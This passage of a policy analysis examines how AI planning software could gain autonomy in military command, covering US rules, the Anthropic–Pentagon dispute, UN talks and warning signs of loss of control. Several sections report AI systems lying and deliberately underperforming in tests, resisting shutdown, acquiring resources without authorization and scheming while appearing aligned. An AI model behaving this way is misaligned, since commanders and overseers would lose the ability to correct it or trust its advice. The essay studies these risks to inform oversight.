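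These requirements are the closest current US policy comes to a check on command software, but they are very general. A staff that could switch off its planning agents at any time would probably meet the definition of control, even if it had approved their top-ranked plan every day for a month. The memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level, but the obligations in that passage concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't cover how a commander should weigh a program's advice about objectives or losses.

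### A Senate limit on planning attacks

The most direct attempt to regulate command is in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment," or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. For fully autonomous weapons, the bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

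The nuclear ban applies at the top of the chain of command, and it would hold whether or not any weapon was autonomous. The rule on planning would reach the middle of the chain, where staffs choose between the bridge and the radar. Putting these rules into law would also make them harder to remove, because only Congress can repeal a statute, while a defense secretary can rewrite a directive.

The bill weakens its planning rule by not explaining what human judgment would involve. A commander who spent an hour comparing three plans would clearly satisfy the rule, but one who glanced at the top plan for nine seconds and approved it might too. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated in six months, which is a reason to avoid too much technical detail. But Congress could require that commanders have time and information for the decision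 without describing the software.

Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the bill's final text in late November. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defense budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. That ties the AI rules to larger disputes. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists total defense spending and renewed military action against Iran as the hardest. Negotiators could easily drop a few paragraphs on AI to reach an agreement. If they don't finish, the bill will pass to the next Congress, where Democrats will lead both chambers and have promised closer oversight of the Pentagon.

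### Two more years in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They held a review conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026.

Countries at the UN talks agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots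 End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty could leave this forum and negotiate among themselves. In October, by the Red Cross's count, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations. A separate treaty would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

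The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets. Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The June draft that Sari quotes could cover headquarters software that sends targets straight to a drone, but it would be hard to apply to a program that gives a general three plans to read. The conference did not extend the talks to planning software.

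Extending them would also make an agreement harder to reach and to check. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia used a drone's wreckage to infer that software had chosen the target. Because a planning program leaves nothing on the battlefield, inspectors would need a staff's records to find out how the program had been used, and few armies would hand those over.

### What Anthropic refused

The clearest test of a limit on autonomous weapons came from a supplier, Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but in September 2025 it insisted on access for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and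 "lethal autonomous warfare," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

In January 2026, the Pentagon extended the demand to AI suppliers generally, adopting a policy that they must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic still refused. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In early March, Hegseth formally labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Contractors could no longer use it in their work for the department.

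Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also accepted that the military, rather than a private company, must make operational decisions. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making."

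The Pentagon was concerned that it could not depend on a product whose maker might limit what it did. Anthropic trains some of its restrictions into Claude itself rather than relying only on contract terms, so an officer could discover during an operation that the model would not do something the department considered lawful and necessary. NSPM-11 later turned this concern into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that forces rely on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

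Two courts have ruled, and they reached different results because they applied different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, 2–1 |
| Who can be a risk under the law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
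| How the court saw Anthropic's limits | Good-faith enforcement of contract terms | Manipulation of how Claude works, whatever the motive |

The California judge, Rita Lin, also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim. Its majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that intentions did not matter under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had meant.

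On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision had been reported by late November, so the ban on Claude in Pentagon work remained in force.

### Did the limit touch command?

Anthropic's limit on weapons appears to have allowed most uses in command. Claude could read intelligence, suggest targets and draft plans, as long as a person decided whether to strike. It reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. The campaign began just after Trump's order to stop using Claude, while the model was still in the Pentagon's systems.

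"Helped orchestrate" could mean that Claude sorted reports for analysts, or that it ranked the targets and matched weapons to them. If it ranked the targets, it was helping to set the priorities of a major air campaign. Its maker was refusing at the time to let it run a fully autonomous weapon, but ranking targets would not have broken that rule.

Early in the war, an American strike also hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS reports that the school had been labeled a military facility, apparently because of outdated data, but does not establish that Claude recommended the strike. A limit on autonomous weapons might not prevent this kind of error, because the person who approves a strike may have no better information than the software.

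The limit might have mattered more if the Pentagon had wanted to go further. Anthropic's petition uses the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare," which is arguably broader than "fully autonomous weapons." It could cover a headquarters program that chose targets and ordered strikes without human approval, even if the missiles themselves were decades old. On that reading, the company's limit applied to command as well as to drones, but it would still have allowed a program that only gave advice, even if people always followed it.

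The Pentagon's response affected headquarters far more than the company's limits had. To get rid of two restrictions, the department stopped using Claude even for staff work the company permitted. Headquarters could still get AI from OpenAI, Google and other companies, which had agreements to supply the same classified networks. A single supplier's refusal can delay a particular use, but refusals become a barrier only if most capable suppliers refuse the same thing. The "any lawful use" policy and what happened to Anthropic's contract both make widespread refusal less likely.

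This case is good evidence that a limit on weapons need not slow AI in command. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a government ban, because Anthropic's rule covered only its own products and the Pentagon refused to accept it. A ban that kept autonomous drones out of the whole force could still reduce the pressure on staffs that the step-by-step view describes.

### Objections inside the armed forces

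Officers have their own reasons to resist. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties apply however an attack was planned, so a commander can't escape them by blaming a program. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for AI tools with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself." An officer who could be investigated for an attack therefore has good reason to ask how a program found its targets.

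But legal responsibility covers only part of what a commander decides. Attacking the wrong bridge can waste a brigade without breaking any law. The law of war therefore gives officers a stronger reason to question a machine's choice of target than its choice of campaign.

Distrust has stopped military automation before. It kept the LOCAAS flying weapon out of service and led to Patriot crews losing their authority to fire. The mistakes people feared or saw in those cases were easy to recognize, but a bad campaign plan may never cause such an obvious accident. Headquarters software has also met little visible resistance so far. Many of Maven's users may rely on it for routine reports without trusting its recommendations, but they could become less wary as they get used to it.

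Testing is a more formal obstacle, and some of the rules apply to software for both weapons and command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on September 8, 2026. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-written change to functions critical for safety or security. The guidance covers mission-critical software generally, so these checks could catch a fault in a drone's navigation or in a planning program. They can't catch bad judgment, because a planning program with no coding errors could still recommend an attack whose losses the division couldn't sustain.

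Meanwhile, Hegseth is speeding up some reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he signed new instructions for counter-drone systems on September 28. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need, and equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should count delay as a risk. These rules are sensible for a unit under drone attack, but they also make it harder for reviewers to reject a request. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, but applying the same approach to planning software would make testing much less of an obstacle.

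### Which barriers reach headquarters?

| Barrier | Effect on autonomous weapons | Effect on software that advises commanders | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review before development and fielding | Almost none, unless the software can launch attacks | 2023 text in force; no public revision |
| NSPM-11 | People must be able to monitor and correct it | The same | In force |
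| Senate defense bill | Testing rules and incident reports | Human judgment in attack planning; no AI decision on nuclear use | Under negotiation |
| UN talks | Possible bans and restrictions | Possibly some, if the software forms part of a weapon | Two more years of work |
| Anthropic's limits | No fully autonomous use | Little, if people decide on strikes | Pentagon has excluded the company |
| Law of war | Applies to every attack | Applies to the resulting attacks, but not to poor strategy | In force |
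| Rules on AI-written code | Human review of critical changes | The same | In force |

The directive and a possible treaty would do the most to hinder the step-by-step route, because they could limit the number of autonomous drones a staff has to keep up with. Neither would prevent the overload that comes from target-finding software such as Maven.

If autonomy in command develops separately from autonomy in weapons, the Senate's planning rule is the only one of these barriers that addresses the right decision, and it is neither law nor clearly defined. Where the two levels have joined, the most useful rules require a person's approval before a headquarters program can send an order to fire. The directive may already cover such a program, but a person who approves each strike would still not control how targets are ranked.

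### Does regulating weapons build the habit?

Supporters of arms control could answer that regulation should start with weapons. People understand the danger of a machine that kills by itself, and governments that have learned to regulate such machines would have the officials, tests and vocabulary to regulate autonomy in command later.

There is some evidence that the spread by precedent Volokh described can also work in favor of regulation, extending limits on weapons to staff work. The Senate's rule on planning attacks uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, where it was a standard for weapons. Gallego used the revision of a weapons policy to ask about programs that only recommend targets.

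The habit has formed slowly, though. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate proposal came more than thirteen years later, after AI had reportedly helped plan attacks in a major war. That war may have influenced senators more than their experience with the directive did. The phrase is also still vague in the Senate proposal. For weapons, the directive at least adds tests and named officials who must approve the result. The Senate's planning rule has no equivalent for a program that ranks a hundred targets or drafts a campaign.

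Regulating weapons first can make command harder to regulate. If an autonomous weapon needs two senior reviews and a decision-support system needs neither, a company has a reason to add an approval button to its product and call it decision support. If officers then approve whatever the software recommends, the software in effect still makes the decisions, but without either review.

A rule designed for command could require the commander of the division at the river to personally set the value of the bridge and the radar, approve any change in acceptable losses, and see at least one option that the software had rejected. These requirements do not depend on how the drones choose their targets, so Congress could adopt them without waiting for the Pentagon's revised directive or the end of the Geneva talks.

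## What early signs would each route give, and of what danger?

Military command could become autonomous without anyone announcing it, because commanders would only have to stop rejecting their software's recommendations. A rule that requires a general to decide how much a bridge is worth helps only if someone notices when the general stops deciding. The signs a government should watch for depend on which danger it fears.

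Loss of control is a newer fear for armies than bad plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls autonomous weapons a possible "on-ramp" to catastrophes that include loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collected 12 concrete scenarios from earlier writing. Two had military settings, and in both of them people had given AI the job of coordinating forces. This is a tiny sample of what writers worry about and doesn't show how likely the scenarios are, but it suggests looking for early signs in headquarters as well as in drones.

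### One adviser for twenty headquarters

Suppose an army has 20 divisions like the one at the river. It could put a small recognition model in every drone and leave the planning to human staffs. Or it could have pilots fly every drone and give all 20 headquarters the same general-purpose model, which reads reports, ranks targets and drafts plans.

| | Narrow models in many weapons | One general-purpose model in 20 headquarters |
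|---|---|---|
| Information available to it | What the sensors detect near the target | Reports, plans and supplies across the force |
| What it can influence | Individual strikes | Priorities and plans, if commanders follow its advice |
| Effect of a shared fault | The same wrong targets wherever that drone flies | The same wrong priority in every division at once |
| Aims of its own | Hard to see how a recognition model would pursue any | Possible in principle; no known case in a headquarters |
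| How a failure would look | Wreckage in the wrong place | A plan that may seem reasonable |

Either arrangement can spread one fault widely. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned to recognize vehicles in forests but misidentifies them in a desert. Drones with that model would hit the wrong trucks along the whole front, but the divisions would still fight for the objectives their commanders chose. A fault in the shared planning model could send all 20 divisions after the wrong objective.

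Researchers call this problem algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes the concern that institutions that share a model also share its errors, and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Suppose an enemy decoy has a 5% chance of fooling a planning program each night. If the 20 headquarters use programs that fail independently, the decoy fools an average of one headquarters a night, and the chance that it fools ten or more on the same night is about one in 90 million. If they share one program, the average is still one a night, but the decoy fools all 20 headquarters on an average of one night in 20 and none on the other nights.

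Buying from several companies would only partly help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that separate systems built on the same pre-trained components tend to exclude the same people. The risk to the 20 headquarters therefore lies somewhere between the two calculations, and research on civilian tasks such as hiring can't show where. Even measuring it is contentious because, as Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement a researcher expects from independent models.

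*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns against relying on a quick analogy with crops, and finds some considerations that favor a single algorithm. For an army, one of these would be repair, since fixing a shared model fixes it in every headquarters. But armies may not centralize that far. Burdette, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, treats centralized versus decentralized command as one of the competitions that AI could change, though research in the field is still at an early stage.

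Autonomous weapons can do great harm even if they don't influence command. A fault that made drones fire across a border could start a war in minutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a warning that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm a crisis if another country mistook an AI accident for an attack.

### What if the model had aims of its own?

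Besides shared faults, which need no intention, some researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning systems whose objectives differ from what people intended. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how war could lead armies to give such a system more information, the power to issue commands, and permission to act without human approval. A recognition model in a drone has little information and no power over other units, even if the drone can strike without approval. A planning model would have the information from its first day, because it must read the army's reports to draft plans. The army would decide whether to give it the power and permission too.

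In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre calls AI "scheming" a "new kind of insider threat" for militaries, and notes that AI systems have lied and deliberately underperformed in tests. Headquarters matter more than drones for this threat because a misaligned model could give bad advice to 20 staffs, not just the one that a disloyal colonel can mislead.

Skeptics have several good replies. Erskine and Miller do not expect AI to escape human control and worry more about leaders deferring to software. Stix and colleagues noted in 2025 that experts appeared to think AI was not yet capable of causing a serious loss of control, and Kempkey and colleagues call this danger the most speculative part of their own argument. The 20 headquarters would also run separate copies of the model, with different data and instructions, and it isn't obvious why the copies would act together.

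The army would need to watch for much the same signs even if the skeptics are right about the cause. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it without an AI gaining it. The paper also distinguishes levels of control. A division whose drones hit the wrong trucks has lost control of its strikes, but its commander can still call off the operation. A commander who approves every plan after nine seconds has lost control at a higher level, even if every drone works perfectly.

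The shared adviser is therefore the greater danger for influence over a whole force, whether the cause is a fault, a misaligned model or a staff that has stopped checking its advice. Splitting the work among different models would reduce the risk of one shared fault but add another risk. Kempkey and colleagues warn that different AI systems and people can interact in ways that are hard to predict, even if each system works as intended.

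### What should happen first?

If the step-by-step view is right, then before software takes over command, each operator should be supervising more drones, commanders should be ordering effects ("stop the crossing") rather than movements, and swarms should be assigning values to their targets themselves. The units with the most autonomous weapons should adopt planning software first, because their staffs would be the first to fall behind.

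If the tracks are separate, we would expect headquarters with few autonomous weapons to adopt the software early. Kempkey and colleagues argue that long wars wear down institutions, especially in fragile states, and that AI may then replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. If so, adoption would depend more on the shortage of staff officers than on the number of drones. They also accept that war could slow adoption, because leaders may prefer reliable systems to new ones.

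Once a headquarters has the software, the signs of growing autonomy are the same on every view: wider permissions, looser doctrine, shorter reviews, fewer rejections and agents that can issue orders. Only where and when these signs appear can help identify the route. On the separate-track view, they would appear in headquarters before the weapons change much, while on the step-by-step view they would appear after the weapons have changed. On the joined-systems view, a wider permission in the planning software would also change what the weapons can do.

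| Sign | Which view predicts it | Who could observe it | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More drones per operator | Step-by-step | Units and manufacturers; outsiders at trials | Over 100 vehicles, some simulated, in a 2021 exercise; generally one drone per pilot in Ukraine |
| Orders given as effects | Step-by-step | Commanders; readers of contest rules | A Pentagon contest seeks this; no published results |
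| Swarms setting target values | Step-by-step | Engineers and operators | Research proposals; no confirmed use |
| Units with most autonomous weapons adopt planning AI first | Step-by-step | Defense ministries, from licenses and budgets | No public evidence |
| Headquarters with few such weapons adopt it early | Separate-track | Anyone who follows contracts | NATO acquired Maven in March 2025 |
| Software may act without approval | Separate-track early, step-by-step late; joined-systems if it can fire | Commanders and software administrators | No public case; Agent Network formally leaves decisions to commanders |
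| Doctrine lets AI initiate actions | Separate-track early, step-by-step late | Officers; the public if the text is released | US doctrine of April 2026 describes this as a future possibility |
| Shorter review times | Separate-track early, step-by-step late | Anyone with the system's logs | One officer in the Gaza war described 20 seconds per target; no official figures |
| Falling rejection rates | Separate-track early, step-by-step late | Anyone with the system's logs | No public figures |
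| Agents issue orders | Separate-track early, step-by-step late; joined-systems if orders go to weapons | Units that receive the orders | Automated firing instructions in a 2020 test; no confirmed use by planning agents |

The rows on adoption favor the separate-track view, but the step-by-step view has not had a fair test. It predicts what happens after a unit acquires large numbers of autonomous weapons, and few units have done so. It is also getting harder to test in the United States, where Maven is so widespread that most headquarters will probably have the software before the drones arrive, whether or not drones would have led them to adopt it. A better test over the next few years is whether units with many drones give the same software wider permissions than other units do.

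Some of these signs are easy to misread. A falling rejection rate could mean that officers have stopped checking, or that the software has improved. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and officers reject only bad ones:

| | At first | Better software | Less careful officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that officers catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Recommendations rejected | 80 | 40 | 40 |
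| Bad recommendations approved | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The rejection rate falls from 8% to 4% in both later cases, but the number of bad approvals halves with better software and triples with less careful officers. An army could tell the cases apart by planting flawed recommendations in an exercise and counting how many its officers catch. Short review times are also ambiguous, because an officer may need only seconds for an easy case.

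### Which came first in four countries?

No country is known to have reached command-level autonomy as defined here, so the closest available comparison is between weapons that select targets and software that helps people direct forces.

| Country | Autonomy in weapons | Software for directing forces | Which came first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CAPTOR mine, 1979 | SAGE, late 1950s; Maven, from 2017 | Software | Good on dates |
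| Ukraine | Drones that can finish an attack after losing their link, by 2025 | Delta, from 2016 | Software, though people still make its decisions | Moderate |
| Israel | Harpy, late 1980s or early 1990s | Lavender and Gospel, publicly known since the Gaza war | Weapons | Good on order, weak on cause |
| China | Swarm carrier and robot patrol ship, demonstrated by 2024 | ChatBIT, demonstrated by 2024 | Unclear | Weak |

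Israel is the only one of the four that clearly fits the order in the step-by-step view. Sources disagree about the Harpy's date (Simmons-Edler and colleagues put it in the late 1980s), but they all place it so long before Lavender that it probably did little to bring Lavender about. Lavender nominated targets for people to approve, so even in Israel the sequence stops well short of a machine choosing objectives.

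American planners wanted AI in weapons and in command at the same time. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024) quotes the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government. That report called for AI in "command and control, weapons, and logistics" in a single sentence. This fits poorly with the view that autonomy in weapons leads to autonomy in command, but a list of priorities doesn't show what an army would have bought if it had left AI out of its weapons.

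In Ukraine, Delta came first, as a shared map, but drones have since moved further toward acting alone than Delta has toward planning. After nearly five years of full-scale war, there is no sign yet that autonomy in weapons has led to autonomy in command.

The Chinese row comes from a list of systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled from public data for 2019 to 2024. The list includes the Jetank drone carrier, the JARI patrol ship and ChatBIT, which they class as a command system of the Chinese military. A public demonstration doesn't show when work on a system began or whether forces now use it. Chinese strategists were discussing AI in command by 2016, but that doesn't mean the military had the capability.

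Secrecy may distort the signs in all four rows. Manufacturers display drones at arms fairs, while planning software stays inside headquarters, so weapons could appear to come first only because outsiders hear about them first.

Four countries are too few to settle a question about causes. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition, such as the Harpy, across 16 countries. Researchers could check whether those countries adopted planning software sooner than countries with similar wealth and technology but no such weapons. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the step-by-step view.

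### What outsiders can and can't observe

Contracts, budget requests and contest rules are mostly public, at least in the United States. They show what an army wants and roughly when. Scharre thinks slow bureaucracy, procurement and military culture hold back AI more than policy does. If he is right, faster purchasing would be an earlier sign than a new directive.

The most informative signs are usually secret, including which actions the software may take without approval, how long officers spend on each recommendation and how many they reject. Weapons are only somewhat easier to study. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are vague about what loitering munitions can do and whether forces have used their autonomous modes in combat. They add that "human in the loop" increasingly means a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the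 weapon is doing.

They want governments to publish detailed reports on autonomous weapons and to place watchdogs in the command centers that run them. The watchdogs would be particularly useful for detecting autonomy in command, because they could see what officers look at before approving a plan. Armies have legitimate reasons to hide some of this from their enemies, but they could report review times and rejection rates to legislators in private.

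Other signs may never be recorded. A log can show that a commander picked the top-ranked plan in nine seconds, but not what the commander would have picked without the ranking or which options the software failed to produce. An army could recover some of this information with little effort. If commanders wrote down their own choice before seeing the software's in one case out of twenty, the army would learn how often the advice changed the decision.

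### Signs that come too late

Many warnings would arrive after an army had lost the ability to act on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people gradually losing control through small decisions, each a sensible way to save time or money, until removing AI from the military would endanger the country. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because nobody may be able to say when it happened. The planning software can also change after an army has tested it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models that advise commanders may drift in ways their operators can't detect.

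A lost battle would be a late and ambiguous sign. Kempkey and colleagues identify three obstacles to catching a loss of control in a war zone. Monitors may lack reliable information, they may be unable to attribute the trouble to AI, and there may be nobody with the access or authority to shut the system down. If a division at the river attacked the wrong target, its staff could blame the model, an old map, enemy deception or bad luck. Kempkey and colleagues point out that satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring might make the war zone easier to observe. These tools would help less with observing what happened on a screen in headquarters.

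The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a method from intelligence agencies to get earlier warning of a loss of control. It separates indicators, which are behaviors that might signal such a loss, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviors. Its indicators include deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Its scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. Measurable harm first appears at level 4, so a government that waits for harm before acting is only one level away from being unable to correct the problem.

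The institute reports that all seven of its indicators have appeared in deployed systems as well as in research, which would put AI in general at level 2 or higher. This is a reason to test planning models before an army relies on them, though it doesn't show that any military system has reached level 2. A clean record is weak evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a scheming model by definition keeps up an appearance of alignment.

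An agent's first unapproved order to a real unit would be the clearest sign in the table, but by then the staff might no longer be able to do the work without software. Armies can measure that ability earlier. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, people working without AI needed about 16 minutes to produce three options. If the same kind of team needed an hour a few years later, the Air Force would know that switching off the software had become dangerous, even if its doctrine still left every decision to a commander.
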